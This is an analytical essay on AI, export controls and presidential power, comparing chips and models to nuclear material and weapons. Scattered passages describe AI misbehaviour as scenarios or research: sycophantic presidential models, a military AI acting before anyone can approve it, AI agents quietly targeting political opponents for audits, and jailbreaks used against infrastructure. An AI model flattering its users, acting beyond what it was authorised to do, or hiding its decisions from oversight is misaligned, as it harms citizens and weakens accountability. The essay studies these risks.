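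The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the H200 arrangement routes chips through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff before they continue to China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Congress voted on neither deal. No president licensed plutonium to an adversary for a share of the price. If the chips are as dangerous in Chinese hands as the controls imply, a quarter of the revenue is poor compensation for the risk.

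The deal produced little at first. Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing was holding up the deliveries. It issued its own import licences case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Kessler, meanwhile, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

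Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in its third quarter and announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At roughly $30,000 each, the sales would amount to about 80,000 chips.

Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips limits this leverage, because a president can't bargain with a licence China doesn't want. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks China would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. China has no domestic alternative to ASML's best machines or Korean memory, so the American position is strongest at the earlier stages of production, although the president has less to sell there.

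### Smuggling and renting

On the day in December 2025 that Trump announced the H200 sales, federal prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including some H200s.

A larger case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the government's account in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

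That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict the sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If Trump was right, officials set aside a security rule to protect a trade truce. Officials with discretion over licences can also choose not to enforce them, and Congress and the public may not learn of such a decision for a year or more.

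Renting was a bigger gap in the rules than smuggling, because a Chinese company could use American chips in Malaysia without moving them. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 is meant to close it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An H100, the Nvidia chip that many analysts use as a unit of compute, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The department mostly avoids the doubt over whether using a computer from abroad is an export, because it licenses the chips instead of the remote use.

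The rule also shows how freely a White House can rearrange this power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which runs the export licensing system. Agencies don't normally announce that someone else wrote their rules. The most likely explanation is that the Commerce Department had lost the argument over Megaspeed.

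### Leverage over allies

Governments can use export licences as a reward as well as a restriction. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Both companies had to meet security and reporting conditions.

A year later the November rule required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, out of concern that the chips might end up elsewhere. It mostly exempts exports to companies with American headquarters, which the exporter only has to report. An American company can therefore generally fill a data centre in Malaysia without the permission from Washington that a Malaysian company needs.

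Allies have noticed their dependence. After the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said it is "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The European Union wants to greatly expand its own data centres and chip production, but Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough in either to make the administration reconsider. He is probably right for now. An ally can switch to a Chinese open-weight model in an afternoon, but building a substitute for Nvidia and TSMC would take many years.

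### What Congress may take back

Lawmakers of both parties have become unhappy with how much of this the president decides alone. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

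- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules.

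The ban would limit the president most, because he could no longer trade Blackwell licences for tariffs or a summit. The 30-day review is weaker than it sounds because, as with the war in Iran, Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses to override the president's veto and stop a sale he wanted. The other two bills would mostly help the executive. Tracking would show officials where the chips are, and the MATCH Act would give them more leverage over two foreign companies.

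With the White House's support, Nvidia defeated a milder measure in 2025. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million on lobbying against that bill. No seller of fissile material ever had this much reason to resist controls. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule alone could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. A president who controls licences has power over Nvidia, but Nvidia also has a lot to offer him, and Huang helped to broker the H200 deal.

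### How far behind China is

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. If $2.4 billion did buy 80,000 H200s, which have the same raw processing speed as H100s, Chinese companies bought about as much computing power from Nvidia in one quarter as Horinger contains.

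The gap between the largest sites seems likely to widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s early in 2028. It also reports that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, Horinger will have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028. However, the trend can't continue forever, and another Chinese site may be larger than Horinger.

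Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number, but they are so much weaker that Epoch AI estimates their total computing power at under 4% of Nvidia's. Even Huawei's newest chip has about half the processing speed of the H100, which first shipped in 2022. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

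These are forecasts for an industry that Beijing is spending heavily to change, and they compare one Chinese company with one American company. The real gap is probably larger because Chinese chips have weaker software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their tools as bug-prone and poorly documented. But American chips that Chinese companies rent, buy or smuggle narrow the gap. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import. Loosening export rules would also narrow it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

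AI Frontiers expected the American lead in chips to be temporary, and it may still be, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about as long as that gap, so by this measure denying rivals chips looks about as durable as denying them fissile material. However, the Soviet Union no longer needed anything from American factories once it could make plutonium, whereas a chipmaker that reaches today's level in 2030 will still be behind Nvidia, whose chips will have improved by then.

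### Eight kilograms, and a target that moves

Plutonium also keeps its value far longer than a chip does. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while a chip loses most of its competitive value within several years as better ones appear. Nvidia claims its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance of Blackwell for the same electricity.

Chip controls are more forgiving of mistakes than controls on fissile material, because they can leak quite badly and still keep a rival short of compute. One theft of enough plutonium gives the thief the material for a bomb, so a nuclear inspector can't accept even small losses. A smuggler who gets 1,000 of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will sell this year has enough to run some models, but far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and the chips will soon be out of date.

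Chip controls can't keep a rival from any particular ability for long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If that factor is rounded to three, matching a model trained on 27,000 H100s today would take only 1,000 of them, running for the same length of time, in three years. About three months later, the number needed would fall below the November rule's threshold of roughly 760.

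The estimate is imprecise, and its data end in 2023. It ranges from a halving every five months to one every fourteen, so the reduction over three years could be anywhere from sixfold to nearly 150-fold. Even the slowest rate is far faster than any improvement in bomb design. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, is still 8 kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6, and the US government has said that 4 can be enough, but physics doesn't allow much further reduction.

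To keep the same ability out of reach, a government would therefore have to lower its threshold every year. With threefold annual gains, a threshold of 760 H100s would fall to 28 after three years, a number that a hospital or a university department might own. Officials would have to license a large part of ordinary business computing to stop a rival from doing what the best laboratories had done three years earlier. Chip controls can still limit, and seem to be limiting, how many copies of a good model China can run and how soon it can train a better one.

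### Does the leverage reach companies at home?

Nvidia needs no export licence to sell a million chips to a data centre in Ohio. The chip export rules therefore give a president little power over the American companies that build frontier models, unless they want to expand abroad or use foreign suppliers that depend on his approval. By contrast, while the government still owned all reactor fuel, it could have stopped any reactor by withholding uranium.

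A president can put some indirect pressure on AI companies. Most of the chips are imported because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the chip tariff that Trump imposed in January 2026 exempts those for American data centres. He could narrow that exemption, or use the Defense Production Act to put a government order for chips ahead of a company's own. Either step would also hurt companies he did not mean to pressure, and he still could not choose what a company trains on chips it already has.

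Congress could give the executive much more control by requiring a licence to operate a very large data centre, as it does for a reactor. Such a law would be practical to enforce. Epoch AI worked out the capacity of the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia partly from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, and American officials could inspect a site in Tennessee more easily.

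## A technology in daily use, not a weapon held in reserve

Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, but inspectors can usually tell a civilian nuclear programme from a military one by examining the material. Power-station fuel is far less enriched than bomb material, so a sample of uranium shows which one a plant is making. Operators also declare how much uranium and plutonium each site holds, and inspectors weigh containers, check seals and compare the totals with the declarations. If several kilograms are missing, the operator has to explain where they went. The method isn't perfect, because the same centrifuges can make both products, and enriching uranium for a reactor is already most of the work of reaching bomb grade. But when a country runs its power stations under inspection, other governments have a fair chance of noticing if it starts to build a bomb.

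An inspector can measure uranium without knowing what anyone intends to do with it. A frontier model offers no comparable material to examine, because the same weights draft a letter and find a flaw in a bank's software. Fable's classifiers had to judge each request mostly from its wording, and a defender looking for weaknesses asks for much the same things as a criminal. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that when the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested Mythos on its own live code, the model linked minor bugs together and wrote code to check whether an attack would work. Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than for any earlier model.

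Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, says in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that there is a huge gap between understanding a vulnerability and carrying out an attack with it. He is right, but the user does much of the work in between, often where the developer can't see it. Lutnick's letter got both models switched off within hours, so the R Street Institute overstates its case when it argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track, such as numbered goods in a warehouse. But Lutnick had no practical way to stop only the dangerous uses, and an American customer who kept access could have passed the model's answers to anyone.

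### Who lost service in June 2026

Anthropic's statement of 12 June objected to the recall of "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably counts everyone who could have opened Fable, since the model was only three days old. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that his country's hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access. *What Anthropic's Fable and Mythos Drama Really Means for Customer Experience Leaders* (CXM, 2026) quotes him more fully. Carns said the hospitals were "piloting" the model, so they probably didn't yet depend on it.

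Security teams lost more. Mozilla had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with an earlier version of Mythos and fixed them all. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). The government first restored access to about 100 American agencies and infrastructure companies (Tauschek and Wong, 2026, *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*), so the foreign defenders waited longer. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser quoted in Scientific American, thinks this hurts American security too, because attackers can enter an American network through a weaker partner abroad.

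Some developers moved to other models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracks traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch easily between hundreds of models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later, while Z.ai's GLM models reached 6.7%. The post attributes much of the shift to the ban, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during those weeks at about a tenth of Fable's price and would probably have won customers anyway. Gordon reports that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter before the order. The whole market was also growing, and by the post's figures Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in the week before Fable came out to about 5.6 trillion in the last week of June.

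The episode was therefore only a mild test of how disruptive it is to withdraw a model. Anthropic's older models kept running, and few businesses had built anything on Fable in three days. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate work, such as summarising documents and answering customers, doesn't need the best model available. A president can probably withdraw the newest model without stopping much ordinary business, provided the older ones remain. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would be far more disruptive. Those companies would also have to bear the loss themselves, because most suppliers' standard terms leave regulatory risk with the customer, according to lawyers cited by CXM.

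Civilians also lose less when they are denied nuclear technology because it has good substitutes. While the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept Peach Bottom closed, the owner bought electricity elsewhere and households still had power. An older model can likewise replace Fable for drafting letters, but it may not be good enough for a bank's security team. An older model that was good enough for that team would also be good enough for many of the hackers the ban was meant to stop.

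### What the public wants

Few Americans in the 1940s had direct contact with atomic energy, but a large share of voters now use AI or work with people who do. Most of them want it more tightly controlled. In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026). The Miami Herald reported that in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly two-thirds of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center found this view among 53% of Republicans, and even among 43% of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive. In May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead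 of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

Far fewer want the president in charge. In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. The Annenberg survey found that 52% preferred the federal government to the states as the leading regulator, but federal regulation could be either a law passed by Congress or an order from the White House. These surveys all predate the June shutdown, so they measure worry about AI in general, not how people feel when officials take a model away.

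TikTok's case suggests that widespread use can protect a technology from Congress while strengthening the president. In January 2025, after the Supreme Court upheld the law against the app, TikTok went offline for some hours for about 170 million American users. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and extended the reprieve several times. The app's popularity made Congress's ban hard to carry out, and for months the app's survival in the United States depended on the president. A president who could suspend restrictions on a popular AI model would have similar influence over its maker.

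### Power through use

The United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the arsenal has given its presidents power throughout that time because an enemy who believes a launch is possible may back down. An AI model gives a president almost nothing unless people use it. The advantages of AI come from thousands of ordinary tasks, and they grow as more officials use it and as the models improve.

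AI Frontiers argues that AI's value rises gradually, like that of aircraft carriers, combustion engines and electricity, while the value of a nuclear bomb is all or nothing. As evidence about the bomb, it cites the American and Israeli bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which followed decades of worry that Iran might build one. It also expects most military uses of AI to be tasks such as decision support, which a slightly older model may handle well enough.

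If the value of AI is continuous in this way, a president needs many people's help to get much of it. Agencies must buy computing power, connect the models to their records and persuade staff to use them. Congress can cut a programme's funding halfway through and a court can suspend it, but neither can stop a missile in flight. Gradual growth also helps the executive, though, because an agency that uses AI a little more each month may never do anything striking enough to force a vote in Congress. Hiroshima, by contrast, forced Congress to decide within a year who would own the bomb.

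AI Frontiers makes an exception for a superintelligent system, which might give whoever built it first a lasting lead and so make possession matter as it does with nuclear weapons. The article treats this as speculative, but its argument depends on AI never giving anyone such a lead.

### AI as a new industrial revolution

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, makes the fullest argument that daily use should change how governments control AI. He wrote it in March in reply to Ben Thompson's claim that no state would let a private company set terms for nuclear weapons. Patel agrees about nuclear weapons, but he thinks AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed almost every kind of work. Thompson's reasoning, applied to nineteenth-century factories, would have let governments requisition any plant and destroy any manufacturer who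 refused an order.

Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including poison gas and bombers. Patel argues that free societies made rules about those weapons but left most of industry in private hands. He wants governments to do the same with AI by banning its use for destructive acts that would also be wrong if a person did them, such as cyberattacks. He also wants laws against the state's misuse of AI, especially for mass surveillance. But he opposes a dedicated AI regulator. He argues that terms like "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a president could apply them to a model that criticised his tariffs or refused to help with surveillance.

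Patel's history is a little too simple. In 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars so that the factories could make weapons, and the Defense Production Act still contains some of those wartime powers. Patel also lists nuclear weapons among the products of industrialisation that societies handled with limited rules, but the US government took over that whole field. His main point holds because the government left the rest of industry alone, but the precedent seems to be that the state takes possession of whatever is dangerous enough.

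Patel concedes that if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, he would not want that company to be private. But he expects many competitors, so the government could buy from another supplier and would have little excuse for seizing one. He and Thompson therefore disagree largely about how many companies will reach the frontier.

### Abilities that behave like weapons

Patel's proposal also works poorly against hacking, which is already a crime. A ban on harmful uses deters people the police can reach, but many of the worst attackers work abroad, some of them for governments. Finding software flaws at scale resembles a weapon in other ways too. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. According to Tauschek and Wong, an unnamed American official told the Associated Press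 that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a joint test. A government can store such discoveries and use them later, much as it stores missiles.

For this one ability, the nuclear analogy describes presidential power fairly well. The executive already has an internal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, and Congress doesn't vote on individual cases. A president who gets access to a new model a month before the public could add many flaws to those kept for spying.

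A store of software flaws doesn't keep its value as a nuclear arsenal does, though. A president who threatens to use a particular flaw gives the enemy a reason to find and fix it, so cyberweapons work poorly as open threats. Defenders can also use the same model to remove flaws, whereas nobody could use atomic bombs to make cities resistant to atomic bombs. Attackers can no longer use the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox against an updated copy. A ban that takes the model from defenders therefore gives attackers and governments longer to use the flaws they already have.

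### Which decisions allow only minutes?

Sole authority is easiest to defend when a president has under ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles and so has no time to convene anyone. Most of the harm people expect from AI is much slower. CISAC compares this slower harm to nuclear winter, the gradual and uncertain chain of effects that could follow a nuclear war. Its examples are disinformation and political polarisation, and a president does not need to act within minutes, or alone, to deal with either.

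The June shutdown looked urgent because officials chose to give Anthropic 90 minutes. Nobody has shown that an attack was under way, and the two sides then spent more than two weeks negotiating. A real emergency would be closer to the worst case in the severity scale that Anthropic proposed afterwards, in which attackers use a jailbreak to cripple a power grid or the banking system. Anthropic's engineers could respond to such a case faster than the White House, because the company promised to have staff watching for reports at all hours and to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed one.

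If the company refused, an official would need the power to order an immediate shutdown. Unlike a missile launch, a mistaken shutdown can be reversed the next day, so review can come after the order, as it could at Peach Bottom. An emergency order could lapse after a week unless a court approved it, which would still leave time to stop an attack.

Some decisions about AI will have to be made even faster than a launch decision. An automated cyberattack might spread through a network in seconds, before anyone could brief the president, so operators or software would have to decide how to respond. Similar urgency led Eisenhower to delegate nuclear authority to commanders in the 1950s. Urgency supports sole presidential authority only when there is time to ask one person but not several. Retaliation for a cyberattack usually leaves time to consult several people, because investigators usually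 need days or weeks to establish who was responsible.

Even within that range, a second person's judgement can be valuable. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide that it was a false alarm. Patel thinks the Soviet leadership would probably have retaliated if Petrov had passed the warning on as real. That may overstate the danger, since others would also have had to believe the warning. Patel worries that if obedient AI systems take over such posts, nobody will be there to doubt the warning or refuse the order.

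## How AI could extend executive power in peacetime

The bomb gave presidents some power in peacetime, mostly over people who worked on it. The FBI's checks under the 1946 Act covered contractors' employees as well as the Atomic Energy Commission's staff. The law, now *42 USC 2165*, refers to reports on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty". In 1947, according to the National Archives' *Classification 116*, the FBI also agreed to investigate whole companies and the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy. So an agency that answered to the president was vetting the staff Congress relied on to oversee his weapons programme.

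The weapons complex was also enormous. Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons* put its bases and plants at 15,654 square miles, slightly more than Massachusetts, New Jersey and the District of Columbia combined. The Department of Energy, which inherited the plants, had about 109,000 contractor employees in 1996, some of whom did civilian work. It also held at least 280 million classified pages. In *Closing the Circle on the Splitting of the Atom*, the department conceded that this secrecy had kept many citizens from knowing where the weapons were made or what environmental problems followed.

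Truman's loyalty programme covered every federal employee, but the bomb was not its main cause. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* attributes it to fear of communism and the Republican victory in the 1946 elections. The government screened more than five million workers between 1947 and 1956. About 2,700 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. Kutler's *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450* (1986) describes a system that relied on secret informants. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal to "reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty, which in effect made employees prove their innocence. The Supreme Court avoided the constitutional questions for years. In 1954 the Civil Service Commission admitted that its inquiries had not uncovered a single communist.

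All of this took a great deal of labour. By 1951 the FBI had so many atomic energy cases that it lobbied for a change in the law, and in 1952 Congress moved many of them to the Civil Service Commission. The bomb gave the executive a reason to open files on people, but agents still had to compile and read them. The bomb also did not help the executive decide a disability claim or find out whether an official in Omaha was carrying out the president's policy.

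### Three million agents

Economists call the difficulty with the official in Omaha a principal–agent problem. A principal relies on agents to act for him, but they know more about the work and may want something different. The federal government has nearly three million civilian employees. A president who gave each of them one minute would need almost six years, working day and night. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the Army, would give orders as president and "nothing will happen". Officials can delay an order they dislike or interpret it narrowly, and many officials never learn what the president wants.

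The unitary executive theory does not remove this difficulty. *The Diffuse Executive* (Bernstein and Rodríguez, 2023) explains that the theory accepts that a president cannot control every action and relies on his power to dismiss people who disobey. That power grew on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overturning a 1935 precedent (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The administration has also made some career officials easier to dismiss. But a president can dismiss someone for disobedience only if he finds out about it, and AI might help him detect it.

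### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out the fullest version of the theory in a lecture in October 2025. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) describes four ways AI could let presidents do more and a fifth that would tighten their control over how officials carry out the work. He thought all five would be possible with the AI tools available then or within the next few years.

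The first is emergency power. AI-enabled attacks could keep the country under constant threat, and courts usually defer to a president who declares an emergency. More than 40 national emergencies were already in force. Rozenshtein cited Trump's emergency tariffs as an example, but courts have since struck down most of them, so judges may be less deferential than Rozenshtein feared, at least on trade.

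AI could also let a president flood social media with personalised messages during a scandal. The First Amendment would not prevent this, because it does not restrict the government's own speech. Congress has some control, since it regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised propaganda. The president's opponents can use the same tools, though they can't speak with the government's authority.

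In national security, outsiders can't see what the AI does and officials can't explain it, which the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box". Rozenshtein imagines a military AI detecting an intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disabling foreign military networks within three minutes. In this scenario, the president learns of it over breakfast and has lost control as much as Congress has.

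### Enforcing every law

Rozenshtein also describes how AI could widen presidential power through what he calls perfect enforcement. Governments have more laws than they can enforce. Congress often sets a harsh penalty on the assumption that prosecutors will save it for serious cases, and the Supreme Court generally lets agencies choose their cases because they can't pursue them all. If AI could detect every violation, agencies could no longer use that justification.

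Rozenshtein imagines a president ordering the Department of Homeland Security to build a system that finds every visa overstay and starts a case against each person. The president could argue that he was only doing his constitutional duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed". Courts might even prefer the system to human officials, since it could treat the same violation the same way every time. But without any change in the law, the total punishment would be far greater than Congress intended.

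Detecting a violation is only the start of a case. Many people facing deportation are entitled to a hearing, and most of a million new cases would wait in a backlog. Agencies also keep their records in separate databases, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what they may tell each other about individuals. Tax returns have stronger protection, but both sets of rules have exceptions.

When few people break a rule, even a highly accurate model can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose an agency screens 100 million people, of whom one million have broken a rule, and its model correctly classifies 99% of violators and 99% of non-violators. It flags 990,000 violators, but it also flags 1% of the 99 million people who have done nothing wrong, which is another 990,000. Half of the flags are therefore wrong.

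Even at 99.9% accuracy, the figure Rozenshtein gives for the best facial recognition, about 9% of the flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags is much higher when violations are rare. If Truman's loyalty programme had used a model with 99% accuracy to look for 500 spies among five million employees, it would have flagged about 50,000 loyal employees, and 99% of its flags would have been wrong.

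A model like this could still be useful to an agency that checked its flags. If each check took an hour, about 1,000 officials could review all 1.98 million flags in a year. But unless a statute or a court requires the checks, the executive can skip them and stop people's payments or refuse their visas because of a flag alone. The 990,000 people wrongly flagged would then have to clear their own names, as federal employees did after 1951. The model's unreliability is therefore stronger evidence that the system would be unjust than that it would leave the executive weak. The loyalty programme found no communists, but thousands of people resigned because of it.

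Full enforcement would also fall on the president's supporters, so a president would probably prefer to enforce selectively. A system that recorded everyone's violations would let him choose his targets, and each case might look sound on its own. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer) selecting the government's political opponents for tax audits without leaving a record of any decision to do so. This technology would mostly move discretion to whoever sets the system's priorities, although Rozenshtein describes it as removing the need for discretion. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) discusses a similar shift of discretion from individual civil servants to IT systems, which began well before today's AI.

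### A model of the president's preferences

The fifth mechanism is a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT". White House staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and correct it where he disagreed. Officials would have to submit their memos and recommendations to it for review. Rozenshtein thinks even a diligent president has time for only 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could apply his views to smaller matters such as wetlands permits or organic food labels. Similar tools could search officials' emails for signs of disloyalty. In 2025 the administration's cost-cutting office, DOGE, reportedly began using an open-weight model on employees' replies to its emails.

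Agencies could also let a model decide individual cases. In a conversation published as Goldsmith's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein said it would not be hard to build a model that scores every asylum application. A president who opposed asylum could then set the passing score so high that nobody qualified, and a more generous successor could lower it.

Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, doubted that anyone could train a model to predict what a president wants. He cited a September 2025 attack on a suspected drug-smuggling boat, in which a commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein thought Trump would have approved the strike if it caused no bad publicity. If so, the right answer depended on the public's reaction, which no training data could settle in advance. Goldsmith also pointed out that presidents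 learn from their officials' deliberations, and doubted that the government was competent to build such a system within three to five years.

Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to represent the president's wishes better than the officials it replaces, and that even a 10% stronger executive would matter. His argument is strong for routine decisions that nobody in the White House has time to watch. But a single faulty model could make the same mistake in every agency, whereas the mistakes of human officials vary. And if the president has never thought about wetlands permits, the model has no preference to match, so his staff would have to decide what counts as a good answer. They might gain more power from the system than he would.

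Procedural law is another obstacle. An agency generally has to justify its decisions by the factors Congress made relevant, and a prediction that the president would approve is seldom one of them. Officials could follow the model's prediction and invent a legally acceptable reason, but in 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason appeared contrived. That protection depends on somebody suing, and most people who lose a permit or a small benefit never do.

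A new president would also inherit the system. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) warns that reforms meant to make administration more accountable can make it easier to manipulate after power changes hands. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), warns of the opposite, that automation will entrench the bureaucracy. Entrenchment seems the smaller danger if the system is a model of the president's preferences, because a new president could probably retrain it much faster than he could replace a generation of career officials.

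### Information moving up to the president

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, expects the larger change to come from a model that the president consults himself. He imagines a central program in the Oval Office that draws on several AI agents, perhaps one for each department or kind of task. Each agent would have its own data, so that if one invented a fact about an enemy, the others might not repeat it.

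DiNapoli finds few legal limits on such a model. Most restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still protect Americans from unlawful searches, and the Presidential Records Act would probably require the White House to keep many of the president's questions and the model's answers. Congress could also refuse to fund a model that did not keep such records. It is less clear whether the president may simply defer to the model, since some decisions, such as whether to sign a bill, are his alone.

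Officials would use Rozenshtein's model to learn what the president wants, while the president would use DiNapoli's to learn what officials know. Both are parts of the principal–agent problem, but the second may be harder to solve with AI because a model can use only recorded information, and an official who wants to hide a failure can leave it out of the files. DiNapoli also worries about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to give users the answers they want. Human advisers can be sycophantic too, but they sometimes resign and publicly explain why. DiNapoli's main evidence that a presidential model is inevitable is that company heads and federal employees increasingly use AI. That is a good reason to expect presidents to consult AI, but a weaker one to expect them to rely on it in a crisis.

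### Checks that depend on people

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive against Congress and the courts unless someone acts to prevent it. Data centres and model weights are easier to control from one place than the skills of millions of workers. The executive can also act as a single body, while Congress has to assemble a majority.

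If AI agents replaced officials, the country would lose several informal checks on the executive. Officials sometimes refuse an unlawful order because they object to it or because a later administration might prosecute them. They also leak, which is how Americans learned about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. They usually work slowly enough for a judge to stop them, and a person they harm can usually find out whom they work for. An AI agent could act online, much faster than an official and without revealing that it belonged to the government.

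Leaks may not disappear as completely as the essay suggests, because technicians would still have to run the AI systems. Edward Snowden, who exposed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance in 2013, had worked as a systems administrator. But fewer people would know about any particular abuse, and the government could vet them more thoroughly.

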